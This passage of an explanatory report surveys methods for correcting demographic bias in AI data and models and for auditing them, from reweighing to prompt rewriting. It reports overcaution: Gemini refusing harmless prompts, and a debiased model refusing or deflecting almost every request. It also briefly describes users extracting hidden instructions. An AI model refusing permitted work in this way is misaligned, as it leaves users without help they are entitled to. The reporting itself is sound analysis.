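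Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", changes the recorded outcomes themselves. It uses the same preliminary model to find the rejected women with the highest scores and the hired men with the lowest, then swaps their labels in pairs. The number of pairs is the selection-rate gap times the number of men times the number of women, divided by the total number of people. For the hiring record that is 0.25 × 60 × 40 ÷ 100 = 6. Six more women and six fewer men count as hired, so both rates are again 40%.

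The twelve changed labels also show what people mean by a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Kamiran and Calders prove that a model which matches the record perfectly must lose some accuracy for every point it takes off the gap in hiring rates. In this example, it loses at least 0.48 points of accuracy per point, or 12 points to close the whole gap. But accuracy here means agreement with the firm's past decisions, and if the firm was prejudiced, disagreeing with it may be an improvement. Of the 100 decisions, 84 matched the applicant's real qualifications. At best, the relabelling promotes six qualified women and demotes all three unqualified men whom the firm hired. It must still demote three qualified men, so 90 labels then match. If all twelve changes are wrong, only 72 match. The result depends on the preliminary model's scores, which were learned from the same prejudiced record.

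Kamiran and Calders judged accuracy against biased labels, which they acknowledge is debatable, because any alternative would have required them to guess which labels were wrong. On American census data, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, an ordinary decision tree selected men at a rate 16.5 percentage points higher than women. Deleting the sex column left the gap at 16.7 points. Resampling the borderline cases reduced it to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 84.3%. In general, relabelling and borderline resampling gave better combinations of accuracy and equality than reweighing.

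### When equal rates are the wrong target

All of these calculations assume that group and outcome should be unrelated. That is reasonable if qualified men and women are equally common and the firm preferred to hire men, but it is wrong for many illnesses, which really are more common in some groups.

The weight of a positive example equals the overall rate of positives divided by the group's own rate. Suppose that 14% of one group and 7% of another have a disease. If the groups are the same size, the overall rate is 10.5%, and each sick person in the first group gets a weight of 0.75. If the first group makes up only a tenth of the population, the overall rate is 7.7% and the weight drops to 0.55. A missed case in that group then counts roughly half as much in training as it would without the correction.

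*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) measured this effect in 3,000 simulated datasets in which between 7% and 14% of people had the condition to be detected. Reweighing narrowed the gaps between groups, but partly by missing more cases in the group where the condition was more common. The harm was greatest when that group was a minority. Its rate of missed cases then rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members, and this increase accounted for roughly three-quarters of the apparent improvement. A developer who looked only at the gap would have considered the correction a success. Although the datasets were simulated, the arithmetic of the weights predicts the same result for real patients. Reweighing is much better suited to allocating limited places than to diagnosis, where finding one person's illness takes nothing away from anyone else.

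Weighting the training examples can also fail in very large networks, because a network with enough adjustable parameters can fit every example almost perfectly. Multiplying an error near zero by a larger weight still leaves it near zero. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) examines this problem; ERM is the technical name for ordinary, unweighted training. Even when weighting does have an effect, how well it works depends on which measure of fairness the developer is trying to improve, according to *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025).

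### How OpenAI corrected its own filter

The best-documented commercial use of weights aimed for less than equal rates. In 2022 OpenAI described how it had prepared the training data for DALL·E 2, hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. To remove violent and sexual images, it trained classifiers (models that sort examples into categories) to recognise them. It started with a few hundred examples for each category, then had people label the images that would teach the classifiers most. OpenAI set the classifiers to remove anything doubtful, reasoning that a model can learn something new later more easily than it can forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate any rule.

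To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, but it drew almost only men for "a ceo". To explain this, OpenAI pointed to the sexualised pictures of women in the original data, and suspected that the classifiers themselves might also be biased. Because every picture had a caption, OpenAI could measure the filters' effect by counting words. The count took a few minutes and showed that "woman" appeared 14% less often after filtering, and "man" 6% less often.

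OpenAI explained its remedy with an example about cats and dogs. If half of the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cat photographs and 75% of the dog photographs, two-thirds of the remaining photographs show cats. Giving each remaining dog photograph twice the weight of a cat photograph in training restores the balance.

With real images, nobody could list every category that the filter had thinned out, so OpenAI trained another classifier to find them. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and had the classifier estimate which dataset each image came from. The weight of an image is

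P(unfiltered) ÷ P(filtered).

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Images of that kind made up four times as large a share of the data before filtering, so each remaining image counts as four. In the example with pets, a perfect classifier would give a dog image a probability of 0.6 and a cat image about 0.43. The weights would be 1.5 and 0.75, so the dog image again counts twice as much.

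OpenAI deliberately made this classifier weak, because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of recognising only the broad kinds of image that had become rarer. Applying the weights reduced both changes to about 1%. When OpenAI trained the filtered model further using the weights, its pictures came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had revealed the problem.

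Like the formula for the hiring record, this one divides how common a kind of example should be by how common it is, so the numerator sets the target of the correction. Kamiran and Calders used the frequencies expected if sex and hiring were unrelated. OpenAI used the frequencies in its own unfiltered data, so its success means that the filter no longer added much bias, not that the dataset was fair. The word count is also a rough check, because it would be the same whether the captions with "woman" described surgeons or swimsuit models.

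OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company later also loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material. This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. Yet the people DALL·E 3 drew for early users were mostly white, young and female, and OpenAI responded by changing how the system rewrote users' prompts. The card doesn't report how much the looser filters contributed to the new imbalance, but it shows that removing one cause of a bias can leave a model far from any balance its developer would choose.

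### Swapping words in text

Text has no column for sex or race, so developers use the words themselves to correct it. The most common method is counterfactual data augmentation, which rewrites a sentence about one group to be about another. For example, "He is a software developer" becomes "She is a software developer". In the two-sided version, the developer keeps both sentences, so the data connect the job equally with men and women. In the one-sided version, the new sentence replaces the old one, which avoids doubling the amount of text.

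In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) built a four-part pipeline around this method and tested it on 50 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of web text, news and Wikipedia. The pipeline lists words for each group, measures how often they appear, filters out strong stereotypes and then swaps words in the remaining text. A language model proposes the word lists and a person checks them. For gender, 142 pairs passed this check. The checker rejected "manager" as a male word, for example, because it can refer to anyone.

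The text contained 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones. To score the imbalance, the pipeline adds up the absolute differences between each group's share and an equal share, then halves the total. Male words made up 71.6%, so the score was 0.216. The default target is zero, which means equal shares. Görge and colleagues note that a developer could use population shares instead of equal ones.

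They compared plain swapping, which changes a random half of the eligible sentences, with a more careful version. The careful version skips sentences that look historical or political, uses a language model to choose most of the replacement words and check the result, and stops once the data is balanced. One person then judged 100 sentences from each method, counting a decision as correct if the swap made sense or the method was right to leave the sentence alone.

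| | Plain: cut in imbalance score | Plain: correct decisions | Careful: cut in imbalance score | Careful: correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 44% | 40% | 63% | 77% |
| Age | 85% | 23% | 6% | 78% |
| Religion | 47% | 6% | 7% | 46% |

Swapping works best for gender because English uses "he" and "she" constantly, even when a person's sex is irrelevant. Writers usually mention age or religion only when it matters, so changing it makes the sentence false or absurd. None of the experiments covered race, but race is probably like religion in this respect. A sentence about a city's first Black mayor mentions race because it matters, and replacing "Black" makes the sentence false.

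Plain swapping also reversed the imbalance, which the score does not show. It changed about 190,000 sentences from male to female. Even if each had contained only one male word, female words would have ended up outnumbering male ones by about 425,000 to 403,000. The final score of 0.121 must therefore mean that female words made up roughly 62% of the total, up from 28%. This overshot the target of equal shares, but it appears in the score as a 44% improvement. Careful swapping changed far fewer sentences and almost certainly fell short of the target, leaving male words at about 58%.

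Swapped text can also make a model write worse, because the new sentences differ from natural ones. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a larger model rewrites each swapped sentence with more context. The researchers then test how uncertain the smaller model being corrected is about the meaning of each rewrite, and drop the most uncertain ones, for example the top 30%. In the paper's tests on five models, this reduced gender bias without the usual loss of fluency. All five are small by current standards, and the largest has about a billion adjustable weights.

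### Filtering out stereotypes

Filtering removes harmful passages instead of balancing them. The hard part is recognising a stereotype in ordinary prose. In the pipeline, a small language model first flags any sentence that might contain one. A larger model then identifies features that linguists associate with stereotyping, such as whether the sentence is about a whole group or one person and whether the trait is negative. A formula fitted to human ratings turns these features into a score between 0 and 1, and the pipeline deletes sentences that score above a threshold.

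On simple test sentences written for research, the small model alone matched human judgments 93% of the time. On 134 sentences from the real text, it matched them only 69% of the time, and the scoring step raised this to 80%. The filter can misread a sentence that rejects a stereotype as one that asserts it, and it misses stereotypes that run over two sentences or use a slang word missing from the lists. It deleted 13,452 of the 509,658 sentences that mention men or women. Görge and colleagues accept a high number of wrong deletions for now, arguing that removing too many sentences should not get in the way of reducing bias. OpenAI's experience suggests more caution, since its overly strict filters removed only a small part of the data and still made women rarer in it.

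Even after filtering, a model may learn a stereotype that no sentence in its training text states. For example, it may connect nursing with women if most of the nurses in the text are women. Filtering can also make a model worse at detecting harmful text. Görge and colleagues cite an experiment with models of 1.5 billion weights, in which filtering out toxic text made the models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognising it.

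### Writing new examples

Developers can also use a language model or image generator to create examples of combinations that are rare in the data, such as women described as engineers. They discard the poor examples and add the rest. This costs much less than collecting more data and raises fewer privacy problems. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports that adding examples written by a language model reduced a classifier's accuracy gap between men and women from 7.2 percentage points to 1.9. Plain gender swapping reduced the gap further, to 0.7 points, but overall accuracy fell slightly, to 95.6%.

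Generating examples of a missing group relies on the generator already having accurate information about that group. Deck and colleagues class generated examples as a rearrangement of existing data because they contain no newly collected information. A generator trained on few examples of dark-skinned women will produce variations on those few, and it will reproduce any stereotype it has learned. The method is safest when the developer knows exactly what should stay the same. For example, a developer generating a hundred engineering biographies with women's names knows that the qualifications should match those in the men's biographies, but nobody has a comparable rule for generating the symptoms of a disease in patients whom doctors have rarely studied.

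### From cleaner text to less biased models

Görge and colleagues also tested whether their corrected text produced less biased models. They fine-tuned three open language models, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion weights, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller set of text. Earlier studies had often compared a model fine-tuned on corrected text with the original model, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of the correction from that of additional training. Görge and colleagues therefore added a model fine-tuned on similar text without corrections. They also tested a dataset in which another team had replaced gendered words with neutral ones, such as "he" with "they".

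The table shows results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. For the two columns on jobs, the model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a" 2,000 times. The percentages are the imbalance score converted to shares of gendered words, so 50% is balanced. The next column shows a bias score, ideally zero, for answers to ambiguous questions, and the last shows accuracy on a general common-sense test.

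| Fine-tuned on | Female words, "women's" jobs | Male words, "men's" jobs | Bias in ambiguous questions | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 71% | 79% | 0.112 | 60.0% |
| Uncorrected text | 60% | 80% | 0.016 | 53.6% |
| Gender-neutral text | 55% | 77% | 0.155 | 54.9% |
| Plain swapping | 85% | 36% | 0.056 | 54.0% |
| Careful swapping | 74% | 53% | 0.077 | 54.6% |

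Fine-tuning on carefully swapped text appears to have reduced the original model's bias on ambiguous questions by about a third, but fine-tuning on uncorrected text reduced it far more. The same was true on two of the three other standard bias tests for this model, so much of the apparent benefit came from fine-tuning itself. The drop in general accuracy also came from fine-tuning, and it was slightly larger with uncorrected text than with any of the corrected versions.

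The corrections did have an effect in the test on jobs. Uncorrected text left the "men's" jobs at 80% male, while careful swapping brought them close to balance. Plain swapping overshot, as one would expect from data in which female words had become the majority. Both versions also made the model more likely to describe nurses and others in stereotypically female jobs as women, because they only changed male words to female ones, which added female engineers to the text but no male nurses. Swapping in both directions might have avoided the problem, but Görge and colleagues did not test it.

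Their result casts doubt on other reports of success. Parihar and colleagues list the original models and models corrected in other ways as baselines, but no model fine-tuned on the same news articles without any swaps. Some of the improvement they found could therefore come from the extra training, though this would not explain why their method did better than plain swapping.

The experiments do not show whether corrected data would help if developers used it from the start of training. The fine-tuning text was tiny compared with the models' pretraining data, and Görge and colleagues think it was probably too small to displace what the models had already learned. They recommend correcting the pretraining data as well, but they lacked the resources to test this. Companies with the resources seldom publish such comparisons. So far, there is only weak evidence that balancing a fine-tuning dataset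 makes the model more balanced, even when there is good evidence that the dataset itself is.

### Changing the data or constraining the model

The main alternative during training is to leave the data alone and penalise the model for treating groups differently. Training then minimises the model's errors plus a penalty, which is the gap between groups multiplied by a number that the developer sets. Training is ordinary when this number is zero, and raising it narrows the gap but lowers accuracy.

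Recent work mostly favours such constraints where performance is the concern. Ferrara finds that they typically balance accuracy and fairness best because they pursue both at once, whereas methods that change the data offer little assurance about how much accuracy the model will lose. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) agrees that data methods often struggle with this balance, and says they are popular because they are simple and work with any model. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) prefers a penalty partly because it is transparent, since the developer can adjust one number and see how much performance is lost at each level of fairness.

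Deck and colleagues favor improving the data over using fairness constraints. They argue that constraints impose a contested idea of fairness, raise problems under discrimination law and meet resistance from engineers who believe the constraints distort the truth. They also argue that better data can improve accuracy for one group without making another worse off. Their review describes the methods but doesn't compare how well they work, so it cannot show that data methods perform better.

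Their argument is convincing for collecting examples and repairing labels, but weaker for reweighing, resampling and relabelling. Developers use those methods to equalize selection rates, as they might use a constraint, and both approaches lower the men's hiring rate in the same way. The only difference is that the choice is harder to see, because the corrected dataset contains weights or changed labels but no statement of what the developer wanted.

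Research also focuses too little on correcting labels. In the experiments that deliberately damaged data, false labels did more harm than missing people. Yet only 13 of the 41 studies that Deck and colleagues reviewed try to improve labels, while 23 remove unhelpful examples or give them less weight. Just one considers collecting new labels, and it offers no procedure. If a developer's records contain prejudiced decisions, paying qualified people to rejudge a few hundred cases may help more than any of the formulas, which can rebalance the old decisions but cannot identify the wrong ones.

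## Correcting the model after the data are fixed

Developers often can't change the training data, because pretraining a large model again is expensive and many companies build on a model that someone else trained. Developers can still train the model a little further, alter the numbers it computes while it runs, or change the text it receives.

### Training the model further

Developers can fine-tune a model on examples of the answers they want. An example might pair a biased statement about women managers with a reply that rejects the stereotype.

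Preference training uses comparisons instead. The model writes two replies to the same question, and a person, or another AI model following written principles, picks the better one. In the older version, the developer trains a second model to predict these choices and rewards the first model for replies that score well. A newer version, direct preference optimisation, skips the second model and adjusts the weights to make the preferred reply more likely than the rejected one. The target of the correction then depends on the raters' instructions and opinions, and the training can only correct bias that they notice. That may be why, in the dialect study by Hofmann and colleagues, human feedback improved the models' answers about race but not about dialect.

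### Editing internal representations

A model turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. A concept such as "female" often corresponds roughly to a direction in these lists. To find it, researchers can run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and average the change in activations from the first prompt to the second. Let *v* be this direction, scaled to length one, and *h* the activations for a new prompt. Subtracting (*h* · *v*)*v* from *h* removes the gender signal, while adding *αv* pushes the output towards women, where the number *α* sets the strength. Doing this while the model runs is called steering, whereas model editing permanently changes the stored weights.

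*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) applies both steps to image generators. If a prompt leaves gender open, it clears the existing gender signal and inserts a chosen one. If the prompt specifies gender, a gate switches the correction off. Across four generators, the method cut the average gap from parity by up to 87%, with little effect on image quality. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) describes a related edit to the numbers that represent the prompt. It was tested on the generator FLUX with 100 images per profession. The edit made the people more varied in gender and race for professions such as carpenter and judge, which the unedited model had drawn with severe gender bias.

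Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) point out in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* that most methods apply one correction to the whole scene, which is a weakness when a picture shows several people. A hundred pictures of a surgical team could then be balanced overall even though half show only women and half only men. They found that some steering methods made the people within each picture less varied than they were without correction. Their alternative locates each person partway through generation and steers each one separately. It produced mixed groups on two generators, with image quality close to the original.

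### Changing the text the model receives

System instructions are text that developers place before every user's request, usually without showing it. For example, a developer might instruct a generator to vary people's backgrounds unless the user asks for someone specific. Developers can change these instructions in minutes, but the instructions can also add bias. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that generators that use a language model to interpret prompts had a stronger demographic skew than older ones, and that their built-in instructions contributed to it. Its remedy, FairPro, reduced the skew in every model tested by having the language model write a new instruction for each prompt.

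Prompt rewriting adds words to the user's request, for instance changing "a firefighter" to "a Black female firefighter". The software can draw these words from a list with fixed probabilities, which gives the developer closer control over each group's share of the output.

These corrections differ in how much an outsider can see:

| Correction | What a user can see | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
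| Fine-tuning | Outputs only | The weights before and after, and the examples |
| Preference training | Outputs only | The weights before and after, the comparisons and the raters' instructions |
| Representation editing | Outputs only | The code that runs the product, or both sets of weights if the edit is permanent |
| System instructions | Outputs, and sometimes a leaked copy | The full text |
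| Prompt rewriting | Outputs, and sometimes traces of the added words | A log of original and rewritten prompts |

An auditor can learn little about a developer's aim from the weights alone, since they are billions of numbers. Steering is especially easy to miss because it leaves the stored weights unchanged, so an auditor who tests only those weights is testing the uncorrected model. Instructions and rewritten prompts are ordinary text, so they are the easiest to audit for anyone the company allows to read them. A user who gets a chatbot to repeat its instructions can't check that the copy is accurate.

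### Training on debiased examples or showing them

In *Debias It Yourself* (September 2026), Raj, Mansouri and colleagues compared training a language model on debiased examples with putting the same guidance in its prompt. They took five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people and turned each into three steps. For example, when the model is given "Women are too emotional to be good leaders", one technique has it recognise the stereotype, imagine a person who contradicts it, and describe that person in detail. They used a language model to write 67,500 pairs, each with a biased statement and a worked correction, covering nine kinds of bias.

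In the training condition, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 480 examples, most of them debiasing pairs. In the showing condition, they put the three steps in the prompt, either alone or with one worked example. In a revising condition, the model answered first, then received that answer with the steps and a request to remove any bias. They tested three models, with 8, 27 and 70 billion weights, on five standard bias tests.

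The table gives results for the smallest model. The first two tests measure how often the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart, so 50% is balanced. The other two involve working out whom a pronoun refers to, and 0% is ideal. WinoBias measures the difference in performance between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. WinoGender measures how often the answer changes when only the pronoun's gender is changed.

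| | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | WinoBias | WinoGender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65% | 58% | 28% | 19% |
| Training | 64% | 57% | 26% | 23% |
| Showing the steps | 50% | 50% | 28% | 18% |
| Showing the steps and one example | 21% | 30% | 28% | 18% |
| Revising | 46% | 45% | 12% | 16% |
| Training and revising | 49% | 44% | 9% | 14% |

Training alone produced a clear improvement in only 2 of 18 comparisons across the three models, and a clear worsening in one. But 480 examples is very little training, so the result is evidence against brief fine-tuning, not against the much larger rounds that companies can afford.

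Showing the steps appears to have balanced the small model's preferences between sentences, though it left the pronoun tests almost unchanged. Adding a worked example overcorrected, so that the model preferred the stereotyped sentence on CrowS-Pairs only 21% of the time. The study's scores suggest that showing the steps removed the bias on CrowS-Pairs, but its separate statistical comparison found no clear improvement there for the small model and a clear worsening for the largest.

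Revising was the most reliable approach. Revising alone and revising after training had the two best average ranks on every model, ahead of eleven earlier methods, and both maintained accuracy on reasoning tests. However, revising doubled the time per answer.

The success looks less certain in the small model's longer answers. When the model completed sentences about how other people regarded someone, 34% of its descriptions of a Black person were negative, compared with 12% for a white person. Showing the steps changed these figures to 1% and 9%, which reversed the gap. Averaged over three pairs of groups, showing the steps left the gap at about 9 percentage points, while revising reduced it to about 3.

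In another test, with 50 completions per method, showing the steps lowered the average harm score from 0.96 to 0.08 out of 6. But the model then refused or deflected almost every time, and its evasion score rose from 0.10 to 1.90 out of 2. Training combined with revising, the best method overall for this model, made it just as evasive. Training alone lowered harm only to 0.76 but kept the model answering. Raj and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether their methods change how a model handles social cues or only teach it to produce answers that score well.

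The earlier methods that Raj and colleagues re-ran provide some weak evidence about preference training and representation editing. The preference method came from work on a different problem, the tendency of search systems to favour AI-written text. It raised the small model's bias score from 3 to 35 on questions where the passage gives the answer, but this is little guide to how preference training aimed at race or gender would perform. BiasEdit, which edits the weights, lowered the largest model's StereoSet score from 60% to zero, which is further from balance, and also worsened the model's reasoning. FairSteer, a steering method, reduced the small model's WinoBias gap from 28% to 22% but tripled its bias score on ambiguous questions. The inventors of these rival methods might have got better results than Raj and colleagues did.

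### How users discovered the change to DALL·E 2

The public got its first close look at such corrections with image generators. OpenAI had already reweighted DALL·E 2's training data to undo the effect of its filters, but the reweighting left the original imbalance in place. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a further change, applied "at the system level" to prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, but didn't explain how it worked.

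Users worked out from unfinished prompts that OpenAI's software was adding words to them. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". The generator would treat any words added to the end of these prompts as the text of the sign. Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that the unprompted words were surprising because generated images rarely include coherent text that isn't in the prompt.

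OpenAI then confirmed to New Scientist that it added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population. If the generator followed the added words, about half of the firefighters it drew would be women, whatever the real share. The sign trick could show that OpenAI was adding words, but not how often or in what proportions, and OpenAI declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

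Critics said the change only covered up the problem. In The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, the AI ethics researcher Casey Fiesler called it a "band-aid" that left the bias inside the model. The bias does remain there, and it returns wherever the rewriting fails to apply, but the change still made a real difference to the pictures people saw.

### Prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3

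By October 2023, OpenAI was using a language model, GPT-4, to rewrite ChatGPT users' vague requests as detailed prompts for DALL·E 3. After early users received images of mostly white, young and female people, OpenAI tuned GPT-4's system instructions so that it would describe a wider range of people when a request didn't specify these traits.

OpenAI tested several versions against its own definition of good behaviour, using scores that are meaningful only when compared with one another. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions alone, citing speed, performance and user experience. It therefore knowingly released a weaker correction than the best one it had tested, and outsiders could not have inferred this from the pictures.

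The rewriting also introduced errors. It added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the potato citizens in a request about tiny potato kings. Adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man in a park changed the park as well as the man. In a concert scene, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, though describing the guitarist as African had no such effect.

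### Gemini's false history

Google added a feature for generating images of people to its chatbot, Gemini, in February 2024 and suspended it about three weeks later. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reports that the images that caused the outcry included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Users also complained that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people.

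Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as people in particular historical settings. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

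Google paused only the generation of images of people. The feature ran on the image model Imagen 2, but Raghavan distinguished the Gemini app from Google's underlying models and did not say where the tuning took place. "Tuned" could refer to further training, system instructions or prompt rewriting, and any of the three could have produced the false pictures.

Google resumed generating pictures of people later in 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, paying subscribers got early access, in English. The company said it had made technical improvements, built better evaluation sets and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It also barred photorealistic images of identifiable people. It did not explain what determines when the new version shows a range of people.

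### Why one rule cannot suit every prompt

Suppose a rule adds "female" to a share *w* of all prompts about people and "male" to the rest, and the image generator always produces the specified gender. Women then make up a share *w* of both the chief executives and the popes in its images. If a developer wants half of the executives to be women, *w* must be 50%, and half of the popes will be women too. Setting *w* to zero makes all the popes male, which is accurate, but it also makes all the executives male.

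The correction therefore needs to consider whether the prompt already determines the person's race or gender. Checking for words about race or gender would leave "a white veterinarian" unchanged, but it would still alter "a pope" or "a German soldier in 1943", where the characteristic is known from history but not stated in the prompt.

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the damage on 756 groups of participants in historical events, such as the American Founding Fathers. A language model labelled each group's race or gender from Wikipedia articles, and two people checked 130 of the entries and found about 93% correct. The researchers then asked DALL·E 3 for pictures, with and without a phrase saying that anyone could have the role regardless of gender or skin colour. The table shows the share of racial or gender categories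 that the pictures correctly included or left out.

| Prompt | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| No added phrase | 64.9% | 78.4% |
| Diversity phrase | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Diversity phrase and step-by-step reasoning | 62.9% | 71.8% |
| Diversity phrase and retrieved facts | 69.5% | 79.3% |

The diversity phrase made the pictures less accurate, but they were far from accurate without it. Asking a language model to reason step by step before writing the prompt restored only part of the lost accuracy. Even when the model had worked out that only men took part, the diversity phrase could still lead it to plan a mixed group.

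Retrieving facts from Wikipedia first raised accuracy above the starting level. This result probably overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers searched for the facts in the same way as they had built the answer key. All the cases were historical, so the experiment doesn't show whether the correction would still work for a prompt such as "a doctor" once facts are retrieved.

### Corrections that depend on the prompt

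A test of context-sensitive correction needs prompts that leave race and gender open and prompts that fix one of them. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) used 20 open prompts, such as "farmer", 20 that fix gender, such as "pope", and 20 that fix race, such as "samurai". They generated 100 images for each prompt and calculated precision, which falls when an image shows a group that doesn't belong, and recall, which falls when a group that should appear is missing.

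Most uncorrected generators had high precision and low recall: they seldom drew a woman as pope, but they also drew few of the kinds of people who could be farmers. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall but more often added diversity where it didn't belong. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the researchers compared random steering with two methods that first query a language model. The language model repeatedly fills in the possible genders and races in a sentence about the face of a pope or a farmer, and the majority answer determines what may vary. Random steering improved recall but inserted groups where they didn't belong. Using the language model's answer to rewrite the prompt gave the best precision and recall of all the methods.

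That is good evidence that a correction can avoid many of Gemini's errors without giving up diversity, though the test used only 60 prompts and another AI model judged the pictures. Some decisions in the answer key are also contestable. For example, it counts "president of the United States" as male, so a picture of a future woman president would be an error.

The method also relies on the language model to decide which roles are open, and the language model has learned stereotypes. If it completes the sentence about a nurse's face with "female" every time, the system will treat nursing as restricted to one gender, like the papacy, and leave the bias uncorrected. Majority voting removes random mistakes but not a consistent bias. Looking up facts helps with popes, whose history is on record, but it can't establish which fictional nurse a user has in mind.

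*T-DIG* (2026) observes that earlier methods fix one idea of diversity in advance, and proposes instead letting users describe in their own words what should vary. This works for people who think to ask, but most users will get the default.

Context-sensitive correction is also harder to inspect than a fixed rule. Anyone who knew DALL·E 2's list of added words and their weights could predict the list's effect on a new prompt. When a language model chooses the correction for each prompt, even the full system instructions don't show how it will handle prompts about nurses or Vikings. Nizam and Davis address this by logging each decision. When their system looks up statistics for a role, it records the proportions, the sources and a confidence estimate. If it finds no reliable figures, it uses equal shares of skin types. An auditor with that log could see which prompts the system treated as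 open and what its target was for each.

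## Testing whether a correction worked

An auditor can learn from a log what a correction was meant to do, but not whether it worked. To find out, the developer has to compare the corrected model with the target and with the same model without the correction.

### How to run the test

Before running anything, the developer writes down a target specific enough that the model could fail to meet it, such as "men and women with the same résumé get interviews at rates within one percentage point of each other." "Less gender bias" is too vague to be useful, because almost any change to a model improves at least one of the many available scores.

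Next, the developer sets aside test data that it used neither for training nor for designing the correction. The data need enough examples of each group and each combination of groups, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a GPT model scored about 361,000 invented résumés. Black candidates averaged only 0.07 points less than white candidates, but compared with white men, Black men scored 0.30 points lower and Black women 0.38 points higher. Gender Shades had used the same kind of breakdown to find that errors were concentrated on darker-skinned women.

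Suitable photographs are hard to get, because many older test sets consist of pictures that researchers took from the web without asking the people in them. In 2025 Sony released an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues described in Nature. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. They consented to the use of their pictures, can withdraw them later, and stated their own pronouns, ancestry and age. The set also records details such as hairstyle and lighting, so developers can look for the cause of a gap in accuracy between groups. For example, some models were less accurate for people who use "she", and Sony traced this partly to the greater variety of their hairstyles. The set is still small for testing combinations of traits. Dividing 1,981 people by two sexes, five regions and four age bands leaves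 an average of about 50 in each group. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the margin of error on 50 people is about 8 percentage points.

If the correction involved training, the developer compares the corrected model with both the original and a version trained further on ordinary data, as Görge and colleagues did. If the correction was an instruction or a filter, running the same model with and without it is enough.

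The cleanest test of a decision is to give the model the same document twice, changing only the name or pronouns. The test needs many names, because a name also hints at age, class and nationality. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. Including a version with no name also helps. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model rated an underqualified résumé lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had no name. Comparing the groups only with one another could have missed that.

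A small test can't measure the gap between groups precisely. If a model selects half of 100 men and half of 100 women, the margin of error on the gap in selection rates is about 14 percentage points. Narrowing it to 2 points takes about 4,800 people in each group. Testing pairs of résumés that differ only in the name requires fewer résumés, because the model usually gives both the same answer and only the pairs with different answers add noise. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo judged 24,024 pairs. It gave different answers in 1,396 of them, preferring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 points, with a margin of error of 0.3 points.

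A developer who checks 36 differences between groups at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about two false alarms even if the model treats everyone alike. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested 36 and used a stricter threshold to account for this. They also planted artificial gaps to check their method, which measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably tell a gap of 0.10 from zero. A finding of "no bias" means little unless the developer knows the smallest bias the test could have detected.

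Finally, the developer repeats the test in the product as people use it, with the real instructions and documents, and again whenever these change.

### Ways a correction can fail

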